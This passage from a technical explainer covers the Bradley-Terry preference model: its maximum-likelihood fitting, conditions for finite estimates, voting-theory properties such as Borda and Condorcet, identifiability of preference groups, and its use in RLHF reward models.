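1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So the probability of finding no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows.

Splitting the options into separate sets of three shows why. Under impartial culture, the way people order one set gives no information about how they order another, so with three people each set independently has a 1/18 chance of a cycle. Thirty options form ten such sets, so the probability of a cycle is at least 43%. For 150 options it is at least 94%. The true values are higher because these figures ignore cycles that involve options from different sets.

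Impartial culture is a strong assumption. It makes all rankings equally likely, so every preference probability in the wider population is exactly 1/2 and no option is better than any other. Any cycle in a sample of people is then due to chance in who was sampled. Liu and colleagues accept that the assumption can be unrealistic and prove a second theorem, in which people draw their rankings from a Plackett-Luce model with unequal strengths. The probability of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of options grows, if all the strengths stay between two fixed positive bounds. The constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of people.

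With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the majority preferences of three people form a cycle with probability 2.5%, less than half the figure under impartial culture. With 101 people, the probability is below 1 in 3,000. Whenever the strengths are unequal, the probability approaches zero as the group grows, whereas under impartial culture adding people makes a cycle of three options slightly more likely.

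Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. Their second theorem gives limited support for this. If a population follows Plackett-Luce, a set of strengths describes its pairwise preferences perfectly. Cycles appear only in the majority votes of a fixed number of people drawn from that population. These cycles are real in that sample, but a larger sample would remove any particular cycle unless its options were equally strong.

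The bounds also restrict which options the theorem covers. If no option can be more than, say, ten times as strong as another, a long list must contain many options of nearly equal strength, and cycles form most easily among these. Such a limit is plausible for a list of competent answers to a question, but it would not hold if the list also contained a growing variety of ever worse answers.

In another respect, the theorems understate how often the Bradley-Terry model fails. Liu and colleagues count a reward model as successful if it gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher score, however small the majority. The ordered profile passes this test, with a first, c second and b third, but no Bradley-Terry strengths fit it. Under impartial culture, three people ranking three options avoid a cycle 94% of the time, but their pairwise preferences never fit the Bradley-Terry model.

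A group can have an overall favourite even when the table contains a cycle. In one of their examples, narrow majorities form a cycle among three responses, while a fourth response beats each of them with a probability of 0.51 to 0.53. Such a favourite becomes rarer as the number of options grows. With three people and n options, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, both under impartial culture and under Plackett-Luce with bounded strengths.

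### When pairwise data cannot identify the groups

Answers about a single pair are not enough to identify hidden divisions in a group. Suppose 70% of answers favour a over b. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three possible sources of such a split: noise in everybody's answers, lasting differences between people, and forced choices by people with no preference. The table below gives an example of each.

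| How the 70% arises | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick a, 30% always pick b | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick a, 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 42% | 30% |

Anonymous answers look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again measures the lasting differences between them, because these differences make two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Repeats can't distinguish someone who has no preference from someone whose preference wavers, so the survey must also let people say they have no preference. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only repeats combined with an option to abstain reliably separated the three cases. Their method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their underlying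 tastes, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look like someone with a firm preference.

Comparisons of many pairs provide more information, since all the pairs have to fit the same groups. Suppose there are two groups, each with its own strengths, and a share w of the answers comes from the first:

p(a,b) = w × s_a/(s_a + s_b) + (1 − w) × t_a/(t_a + t_b),

where s and t are the strengths in the two groups. With n options there are 2n − 1 unknown numbers, n − 1 for each group and one for w. Three options have five unknowns and three probabilities, and four options have seven unknowns and six probabilities, so the data are insufficient. Five options have nine unknowns and ten probabilities.

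Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that five options are enough in almost all cases. They used algebra software to confirm that the equations for one particular pair of groups have no other solution, then showed that the same holds for nearly every other pair of groups and for longer lists of options. Strengths and shares drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of being an exception. This property is called *generic* identifiability, while *strict* identifiability allows no exceptions. In both cases, the choice of which group to call the first is arbitrary.

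Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) describe an important exception in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their example, which is a noisy version of the divided profile, half the people have exactly the opposite scores to the other half. If one half chooses a over b with probability 0.8, the other half does so with probability 0.2. The average for every pair is 1/2 whatever the scores are, so even unlimited data with one comparison per person can't reveal the scores.

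Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that comparisons of two options are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. They prove that such data cannot identify every population, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the data identify most populations made up of two groups. Their theorem assumes exact probabilities for every pair, and separating groups that are nearly alike or nearly opposite would take an enormous sample. The theorem also covers only two groups. With ten options, a population of five groups would have 49 unknowns, more than the 45 pairs available to determine them.

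Asking people to choose from three options can reveal opposite groups that pairwise choices hide. Suppose a, b and c have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for half the people, and 1, 2 and 4 for the other half. All the pairwise probabilities are 1/2, as they would be if everyone were indifferent. But when everyone chooses from all three, a and c each receive 5/14 of the choices and b receives 4/14, whereas indifferent people would choose each option a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that one such three-way choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people and enough variety in the options. The theorem assumes that each person's score for an option is a weighted sum of the option's known features, and that choices follow the Luce formula.

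*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that even a group's average score cannot be learned from anonymous preferences. For example, if everyone picks a over b with probability 0.7, the average score difference is 0.85. If half the people pick a with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, the average difference is 1.10, but 70% of the answers still favour a.

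Several answers from each person would help, because they show which preferences go together. In the divided profile, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, whereas among people who toss coins the two answers are unrelated. This requires a record of who gave which answer. Xiao and colleagues note that usually no more than one person labels each comparison of language model responses. The data therefore rarely show whether a second person, or the same person on another day, would have agreed.

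## What fitting returns, with and without exact strengths

Most people who use the Bradley-Terry model have counts of wins rather than exact probabilities. Counts rarely satisfy the product rule, even when the underlying preferences do, so users look for the strengths that best fit the counts. The usual method, maximum likelihood, returns strengths for almost any set of results, including results from preferences that no strengths can reproduce.

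### The likelihood and the balance equation

Let w_ab be the number of times a beat b, and let n_ab = w_ab + w_ba be the number of comparisons between them. If the results are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor, σ(winner's score − loser's score), for each comparison. This product is the *likelihood*. Its logarithm is

L = sum of w_ab × ln σ(r_a − r_b), over all ordered pairs.

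To find the maximum, consider what happens to L when a's score rises slightly. The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If q(a,b) is the fitted probability that a beats b, each win of a over b therefore adds 1 − q(a,b) to the slope of L, and each loss subtracts q(a,b). The total slope is the sum of w_ab − n_ab × q(a,b) over a's opponents. At the maximum this is zero, so

sum of w_ab = sum of n_ab × s_a/(s_a + s_b), over all opponents b.

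The left side is a's observed number of wins, and the right side is the number the fitted strengths predict for the same schedule. This *balance equation* must hold for every option. For the fifteen people from the first section, a wins 22 comparisons, and strengths of 4, 2 and 1 predict 15 × 2/3 + 15 × 4/5 = 22.

The equation constrains only the totals, so a fit can overstate a's chances against b as long as it understates them against another opponent. L is concave in the scores, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and any strengths that satisfy all the balance equations are a best fit.

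### Zermelo's iteration and Newman's faster one

With three or more options, the balance equations generally have no closed-form solution. Zermelo solved them by repeated correction. He started from any positive strengths and replaced each one by

new s_a = (a's wins) / (sum of n_ab/(s_a + s_b)).

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation differently. He subtracted the predicted share of a's actual wins from both sides before solving for s_a, which gives

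new s_a = (sum of w_ab × s_b/(s_a + s_b)) / (sum of w_ba/(s_a + s_b)).

If every strength starts at 1, Zermelo's formula applied to the fifteen people's results raises a's strength to 22/(15/2 + 15/2) = 1.47. Newman's formula raises it to (10/2 + 12/2)/(5/2 + 3/2) = 11/4 = 2.75. Updating b and then c, each time with the latest values, completes one round. The correct ratios are 4 for a to c and 2 for b to c.

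| Rounds | Zermelo: a to c | Zermelo: b to c | Newman: a to c | Newman: b to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 1.82 | 3.58 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 2.06 | 4.06 | 1.98 |

Newman proves that each of his updates raises the likelihood unless the option already satisfies its balance equation, so his method reaches the same answer as Zermelo's. He compared their speed by counting the rounds until every player's chance of beating an average player was within a millionth of its final value. For simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 rounds and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data, at 41-fold for 247,531 judgments of which of two photographed people looked older and 3.4-fold for plays in a season of American football.

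### Ford's condition for finite estimates

Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. Suppose item *a* has won all its comparisons. The balance equation then requires its predicted number of wins to equal its number of comparisons, but any finite strength predicts fewer. Raising *a*'s score always makes the results more probable, so no finite score maximizes the likelihood.

In Newman's formula, the denominator is zero for an unbeaten option, so its strength becomes infinite in one step. With Zermelo's formula, the strength approaches infinity slowly. If all the opponents stay at strength 1, each iteration adds 1 to the unbeaten option's strength. A program that stops after a thousand iterations would report a strength of about a thousand, a number that depends only on when it stopped.

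The estimates are finite and unique, apart from their common scale, if and only if every division of the options into two groups leaves some option in each group that has beaten an option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. This general condition goes back to Zermelo, and Lester Ford proved it again in 1957. If it fails, at least one group has never beaten any option outside it. If that group has lost to options outside it, its scores fall without limit relative to theirs. If it has never been compared with them, the data don't determine how the two groups' scores compare.

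A preference with probability 1 doesn't always violate Ford's condition. If a always beats b, b always beats c, and a beats c with probability 0.9, then c's occasional wins over a ensure that a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. No strengths come close to reproducing this table, but the likelihood still has a maximum at finite scores. With equally many comparisons of each pair, those scores are 2.31, 0 and −2.31. They give probabilities of 0.91 for a over b and for b over c, and 0.99 for a over c.

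When the condition fails, analysts either drop options or add information. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from one data set so that the rest satisfied it. He also describes a prior distribution that has the same effect as giving every player two imaginary games against an average player, one won and one lost. This makes the estimates finite, but an undefeated player's estimate then depends on the imaginary loss. For example, a player who has won all 30 games against average opponents would have a record of 31 wins in 32 and an estimated strength of 31. After 300 straight wins, the estimate would be 301.

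### Why win totals cannot reveal a misfit

For a fixed schedule, the balance equations depend on the results only through each option's win total, so any two tables with the same totals get the same strengths, even if their individual probabilities differ. The table of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 from the previous section, pooled from two groups with different tastes, gives win totals of 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 for a, 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for b, and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for c. All the tables below share these totals.

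| a over b | b over c | a over c | Embeddable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.875 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | No |

The fit returns the middle row for all five, with scores of about 0.97, 0 and −0.97.

Two theorems show that this always happens. According to *The geometry of random tournaments* (2020), John Moon proved in 1963 that n numbers are the win totals of some preference table if and only if they add up to n(n − 1)/2 and every group of k options has a combined total of at least k(k − 1)/2. The lower limit exists because a group of k plays k(k − 1)/2 games among its own members, and each game adds one win to the group's total.

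A list of win totals is *interior* if every group smaller than the whole set has a combined total above its lower limit. Every such group then takes some wins from outsiders, so for a table that covers every pair, being interior is the same as meeting Ford's condition. Harry Joe's 1988 results imply that every interior list belongs to exactly one Bradley-Terry table.

Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that such a table exists by the maximum-entropy argument from the section on assumptions. If the highest-entropy table with the required totals contains no probability of 0 or 1, its log-odds are score differences. They then show that it contains none. A comparison's entropy rises infinitely steeply as its probability moves away from 0 or 1. Shifting such a probability slightly and passing the change around a triangle of options therefore increases the total entropy,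 even if the other two comparisons lose some. The interior condition guarantees that a suitable triangle exists. Only one Bradley-Terry table has these totals, because its strengths must solve the balance equations, which have one solution apart from scale.

So a league table that lists only wins and losses can't show whether the model fits, even if every team has played every other thousands of times. In *The Soccer Model, Stochastic Ordering and Martingale Transport*, Guo, Juillet and Tang (2025) give (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 as the number of free dimensions among tables with the same interior totals. An embeddable table must satisfy the same number of independent equations, which is 36 for ten options, and the totals contain no information about whether any of them holds. For example, three players each have a total of 1 whether they decide every game by coin toss or always beat each other in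 a cycle, and the fit gives them equal strengths in both cases.

An analyst also cannot use the totals to favour Bradley-Terry over its rivals. Aldous and Kolesnik point out that the same argument works for the linear model with a Cauchy curve if a different function replaces entropy. To detect a misfit, an analyst has to compare the predicted and observed results pair by pair, using a statistical test that allows for sampling error.

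### The closest table in Kullback-Leibler divergence

The balance equation doesn't immediately show in what sense the fitted table is close to the real one. Suppose a share m_ab of the comparisons is between a and b, and the sample is very large. The average log-likelihood per comparison is then

sum of m_ab × [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], over all pairs,

where p is the actual probability that a beats b and q is the fitted one. Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q inside the logarithms splits each bracket in two. One part is minus the entropy of the comparison, which doesn't depend on the scores. The other is minus the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

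D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the average divergence between the actual and fitted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for models that score responses to prompts. A pair that nobody compares has no weight, so its fitted probability can be wrong by any amount.

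For the table of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, with each pair compared equally often, the fit has about half the divergence of each of two other natural candidates.

| Strengths | a over b | b over c | a over c | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.0021 |
| Average of the two groups' scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.0043 |
| Exact for the first two pairs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.0043 |

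Each of the three fitted probabilities is off by about 0.025. The errors cancel within each option's total. For example, a's chances are too high against b and too low against c.

A divergence of 0.0021 is small. After a thousand comparisons, the results would typically be only about eight times as probable under the actual table as under the fitted one. But the divergence can be small even when the error on a rare pair is large, because it weights each pair by its share of the data.

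The divergence also penalises overconfidence more heavily than caution. If the actual probability is 0.9, predicting 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.144, while predicting 0.81 gives 0.031. Both predictions are off by 0.09, but 0.99 implies that an upset happens one time in a hundred when it actually happens one time in ten.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the result by simulation. They built one set of preferences that followed the model, then altered it to make a second set that didn't but had the same best-fitting scores. They trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each set. Both sets of learned scores approached the same target, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.10 for the original preferences and to 0.07 for the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences,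 but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. Some of the 6.6 points may be estimation error, since the figure was still falling at the largest sample size, but no amount of data could bring the error to zero.

### Equal sampling ranks options by win total

When every pair appears equally often, the fit ranks the options by win total. To see why, define

f(x) = sum of σ(x − r_b), over all options b.

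If x is a's own score, r_a, this sum is a's predicted win total plus 1/2, because comparing a with itself adds σ(0) = 1/2. The balance equation makes the predicted and actual totals equal, so f(r_a) is a's actual win total plus 1/2. Since f increases with x, one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher win total.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a fit with a small penalty on large scores. The penalty keeps the scores finite when Ford's condition fails and doesn't affect the order. They identify the ranking with the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option placed below it on each ballot. If the preferences come from people's rankings, an option's average points per ballot equal its win total.

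The Borda count can rank another option above the *Condorcet winner*, the option that a majority prefers to each other option. Suppose that of 100 people, 41 rank the options a, b, c; 10 rank them a, c, b; and 49 rank them b, c, a. Then p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.51 and p(b,c) = 0.9. Option a is the Condorcet winner and also the first choice of a majority.

| Option | Win total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
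| a | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 0.03 |
| b | 0.49 + 0.90 = 1.39 | 0.56 |
| c | 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59 | −0.59 |

Option b comes first because it beats c so often. The fitted scores predict that people prefer b to a 63% of the time, but the actual figure is 49%. So a program that always picks the highest-scoring response would pick b, even though a narrow majority prefers a.

There is a case for b, because 49% of people put a last and only a tenth put b last. The average position is 1.61 for b and 1.98 for a. If the aim is a broadly acceptable compromise, b, which the Borda count selects, is a better choice than a, which majority rule selects. But someone who fits the Bradley-Terry model to estimate preference probabilities hasn't deliberately chosen between these voting rules, and the score for b against a is wrong as a prediction.

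People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, a weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues say preference learning inherits. In this example, the 41 people with the ranking a, b, c could falsely claim to prefer c to b. If 38 of them did so, p(b,c) would fall to 0.52 and b's total to 1.01, just below a's. They would need to coordinate and know something about how others will answer, which paid annotators usually can't do. An organised group of users who rate a public chatbot might be able to do both.

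Honest answers can also lead to a poor result if the people giving them differ from those the decision affects most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons would rank those answers higher because it doesn't have the users' incomes. The majority would gain slightly, while poorer students would lose information they need to pay for college.

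### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

With unequal sampling, the fit need not follow the win totals. If the preferences are the same but nobody compares b with c, the comparison graph has no cycle, so the model fits both remaining pairs exactly. Option a comes first, with a score 0.04 higher than those of b and c.

It takes very few comparisons of b with c to reverse this. Suppose there are N comparisons of a with b, N of a with c, and wN of b with c. If a and b have equal scores, a's balance equation gives 1/2 + q(a,c) = 1.02, so q(a,c) = 0.52, and q(b,c) must also be 0.52. The balance equation for b is then

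1/2 + 0.52w = 0.49 + 0.9w,

which gives w = 1/38. With 380 comparisons for each of the other pairs, a and b tie when there are ten comparisons of b with c, and b leads when there are more. People's preferences are the same throughout.

Suppose the options are three responses that a language model gives to one prompt. Each comparison uses two independent draws from the model, excluding pairs of identical responses. If b and c are equally common, a gets the highest score only if the model already produces it more than 95% of the time. At 95%, b and c each make up 2.5% of responses, so they are paired with each other 1/38 as often as either is paired with a.

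Rémi Munos and colleagues state a general theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023): when a Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences, the best-fitting scores can depend on the distribution the responses come from. A construction from the section on the product rule shows why. If nearly every draw is a, then nearly every comparison of two different responses involves a, and the fit approaches the strengths built with a as the fixed option. If nearly every draw is b, the fit approaches the strengths built with b instead. These strengths agree for every choice of fixed option only if the product rule holds. So if a table covers every pair, has no certain preferences and isn't embeddable, some change in sampling changes the scores. If a table is embeddable, the same strengths fit best under any sampling that connects all the options.

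A fitted score is therefore hard to interpret as a property of the response alone. Two teams could survey the same population about the same responses, collect unlimited data, and still get different rankings because they chose different pairs to compare.

### The social-choice criticism and the single-label reply

Social choice theory studies rules for turning individual preferences into a group decision. Xiao and colleagues list four properties that such a rule might have:

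- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b.
- *Majority consistency*: an option that more than half the people rank first comes first.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns it.
- *Condorcet consistency*: a Condorcet winner comes first.

The table with probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.9 violates all of the properties except Pareto optimality. With equal sampling and complete rankings, the fit always satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone ranks a above b, anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to that option, so a's win total is higher.

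Reward models may lack even this property because they calculate scores from features of the text instead of giving each response its own free score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) examines models whose score is a weighted sum of features. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of the results, such models can violate pairwise majority consistency even when every pair has the same number of comparisons, and they can rank a response below another that everybody likes less. Changing a feature's weight to fit some pairs better also changes the score of every other response with that feature.

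Xiao and colleagues reply that practical data differ from a full set of ballots because each pair usually gets only one label, since collecting two would double the cost. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of the n responses to a prompt, that different people may label different pairs, and that each response can have any score. Every observed preference probability is then 0 or 1, and a response's win total is the number of responses it beats. A response that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, more than any other can have, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels agree with some ranking, the win totals are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, and the fit reproduces that ranking. The fit therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

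This is correct for the labels, but the "majority" on each pair is now one person's choice. In the example, a is the population's Condorcet winner, but it beats both b and c in a set of three single labels with probability only 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. Option b beats both others 44% of the time, c does so 5% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. If a reward model pools single labels from many similar prompts, the average results approach the original probabilities, and b ranks first again.

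The theorem also requires a penalty on large scores, or some other way to handle infinite ones. A response that wins all its comparisons violates Ford's condition, so the unpenalized likelihood has no maximum whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

The assumption that every pair has a label is plausible for some data sets. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking a labeller to rank between four and nine responses, which gives up to 36 comparisons per prompt. Many public data sets have only two responses per prompt, so the theorem is trivially true for them. Under their assumption, the fit also no longer guarantees Pareto optimality, because a single labeller's answers may form a cycle. If the only three labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, the fit ties all three responses, although the only label comparing a and b favours a.

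For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with one label recording the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by the number of others they beat by majority, which is the *Copeland rule*. When everyone has a complete ranking, this rule satisfies all four properties, and it would put response a first in the example. The ranking is better by majority standards, but the method treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority identically, so it no longer estimates preference probabilities. For the fifteen people in the first section, it would replace probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 with three certain preferences, and the scores would diverge even though strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the original table perfectly.

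### Fitted strengths as outcome probabilities

Fitted strengths can also mislead people who use them for something other than predicting preferences. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a *language world model*, a language model that predicts the possible outcomes of an action and gives each a probability. A judge sees two candidate outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. Training then treats the model's outcome probabilities as Bradley-Terry strengths and adjusts them to predict the judge's choices.

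Suppose a ball lands on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, but never in the middle, and a judge prefers whichever of two positions is closer to where it landed. Left then beats middle, middle beats right, and left beats right, each 60% of the time, because the first position in each pair is closer whenever the ball lands on the left. This is the 0.6 table from an earlier section. Its fitted strengths, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.43 for left, 0.33 for middle and 0.25 for right, after rounding. The fit gives the middle about a third of the probability, even though the ball never lands there, because the middle wins comparisons when it is closer to the ball than the other position.

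If left and right each had probability 0.5, all three preferences would be even, and equal strengths would reproduce them exactly. The middle would still get a probability of one third, so the misfit of the 0.6 table isn't the cause.

Shi and colleagues ran the full experiment with a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch. Each push has one of twelve outcomes, defined by where the cube ends up, whether it touches the object and whether it drops. Nine of them count as hazards. The simulation varied friction, delay and position error over 80 combinations for each layout and push, so the true probabilities were known exactly. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict them from a text description, and on new layouts its predicted probability of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points.

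They then continued training on 213 layout-and-push conditions that the model already predicted well, with 64 comparisons per condition in the main version. They trained one copy of the model with the Bradley-Terry formula. They trained another on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, so it adjusted the outcome probabilities to explain why the judge made each choice. The table gives results for two sets of feedback. Its figures for the probability on outcomes that never occur cover the 153 conditions in which a hazard was neither certain nor impossible.

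| Training | Probability on outcomes that never occur | Safe pushes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 39.0% and 43.1% | 12.8% and 13.2% |
| Likelihood with the judge's rule | 0.5% and 0.6% | 1.7% and 1.5% |

Sampling error can't explain the shift. Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated the outcome probabilities that would minimise the expected Bradley-Terry loss, and these assigned 37.9% of the probability to outcomes that never occur. Increasing the number of comparisons per condition from 16 to 1,024 moved the trained model closer to that optimum but left it far from the true probabilities. The judge always answered truthfully, and a model trained on the same answers with the other likelihood did not show the shift.

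The candidates came mostly from the model's own predictions, so the sampling was unequal. In 107 of the 153 conditions, even the order of the outcomes at the calculated optimum differed from the Borda order. The shift hardly depended on the sampling, and stayed between about 35% and 41% under four other ways of choosing candidates.

The practical loss varied much more. The robot pushed if the predicted probability of a hazard was at most 0.23, a threshold chosen before the feedback. Shi and colleagues valued a successful push at 1 and a hazard at −3. By this measure, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.032 less per decision than the model trained with the judge's rule, because it rejected too many safe pushes. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required the true probabilities that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When a hazard was valued at −9 instead, the Bradley-Terry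 model's excess caution made it the better of the two at 64 comparisons per condition.

Part of the misplaced probability fell on four physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that drops below the table and also rests on it. When Shi and colleagues removed these outcomes and retrained the models, the Bradley-Terry model still put about 29 percentage points more probability on outcomes that never occurred than the other model did. The average loss per decision fell below 0.01. A finer grid of 252 combinations reduced the misplaced probability by about 13 to 14%, so some outcomes counted as never occurring were just rare.

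The experiment covers one language model, one task and one simulated judge, but the calculated optimum depends only on the true probabilities, the sampling of candidates and the judge's rule. Another model trained on the same feedback would therefore have the same target, though it might not reach it. The alternative likelihood avoids the problem only because Shi and colleagues wrote the judge's rule themselves. With human judges, researchers would first have to estimate that rule, which Shi and colleagues did not attempt.

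## How reward models use the formula

The fits described so far give one strength to each option in a list, so they cannot score an option that nobody has compared. Developers also want to score the new responses a language model writes, so they replace the list of strengths with a function that calculates a score from the text.

### From a list of scores to a function

Write r(x,y) for the score that a reward model gives to response y to prompt x. The options are now the possible responses to one prompt, and the formula becomes

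p(y,y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), for two responses y and y′ to the same prompt x.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modeling with public chatbot leaderboards, which also use Bradley-Terry. One leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical data set for reward models, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. To estimate N separate scores from random pairings, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as N log N.

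In 1973 the statistician Springall proposed making each score a weighted sum of known features, such as a sports team's line-up or budget, so that a new team has a score before it plays. Reward models also score items by their features, but a neural network computes those features from the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small layer to a trained language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a single number. It does this with a weighted sum like Springall's, but training changes the features as well as the weights.

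The formula does not explain why people's choices vary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the variation to differences between annotators, each of whom adds a personal bias to a response's fixed value. As with the differences between people discussed earlier, the choices follow Bradley-Terry if the biases are independent Gumbel noise. This assumption is doubtful when annotators share tastes for similar responses.

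### The loss and its gradient

Write y+ for the preferred response and y− for the rejected one. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)). As in the likelihood fits of the previous section, the logarithms of these probabilities add up over the comparisons. Training programs minimise instead of maximising, so they change the sign, and each comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)),

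with natural logarithms. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

The Bradley-Terry model is also a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from features. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the score difference is the same weighted sum of the differences in features, so the weights can be fitted by logistic regression on those differences. The regression leaves out the usual constant term because a constant would favour one position in the pair, whereas under Bradley-Terry swapping the two responses must turn p into 1 − p.

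Let d be the score gap r(x,y+) − r(x,y−). The loss equals log(1 + e^(−d)), and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)).

| Score gap d | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |

The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the network's weights, is

−(1 − σ(d)) × (gradient of r(x,y+) − gradient of r(x,y−)).

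Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The slope of the loss is about 7.4 times as steep for a pair scored in the wrong order by 2 as for a pair scored in the right order by 2. For a single label the slope never reaches zero, so even a pair in the right order keeps pushing its scores apart unless other data counteract it. If 70% of the labels for a pair favour the first response, the average slope is σ(d) − 0.7, where d is the first response's score minus the second's, and it is zero at d = 0.847. A pair with only one label has no opposing label to stop the gap from growing. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

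### From video clips to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the first prominent use of this loss with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the one with the better behaviour. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. If a person judged two clips equally good, the loss counted half a preference in each direction. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people could not compare.

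They also changed the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives

p(a,b) = 0.9 × σ(r_a − r_b) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adds to the formula a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. This reduces the effect of wrong labels on training. When the model's rewards for a pair differ by 6 and the label is wrong, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has size 0.998 under the plain formula, close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.04 with the random answers included. However, the resulting probabilities no longer follow Bradley-Terry. If three items have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the first is preferred to the second with probability 0.65, the second to the third with probability 0.65, and the first to the third with probability 0.77, where the product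 rule would require 0.775. The model is still linear, in that each probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, but it uses a different curve, which cannot give any preference a probability above 0.95.

OpenAI used the plain formula to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related and each response appears in several of them. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. They then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored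 highly. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, although some of that gain came from earlier training on example responses written by people.

The same loss is still the standard one. Lambert's book, in its edition of September 2026, describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. Developers have tried many variations without settling on any. For Llama 2, Meta used ratings of how much better the preferred response was, and subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

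loss = −log σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−) − m).

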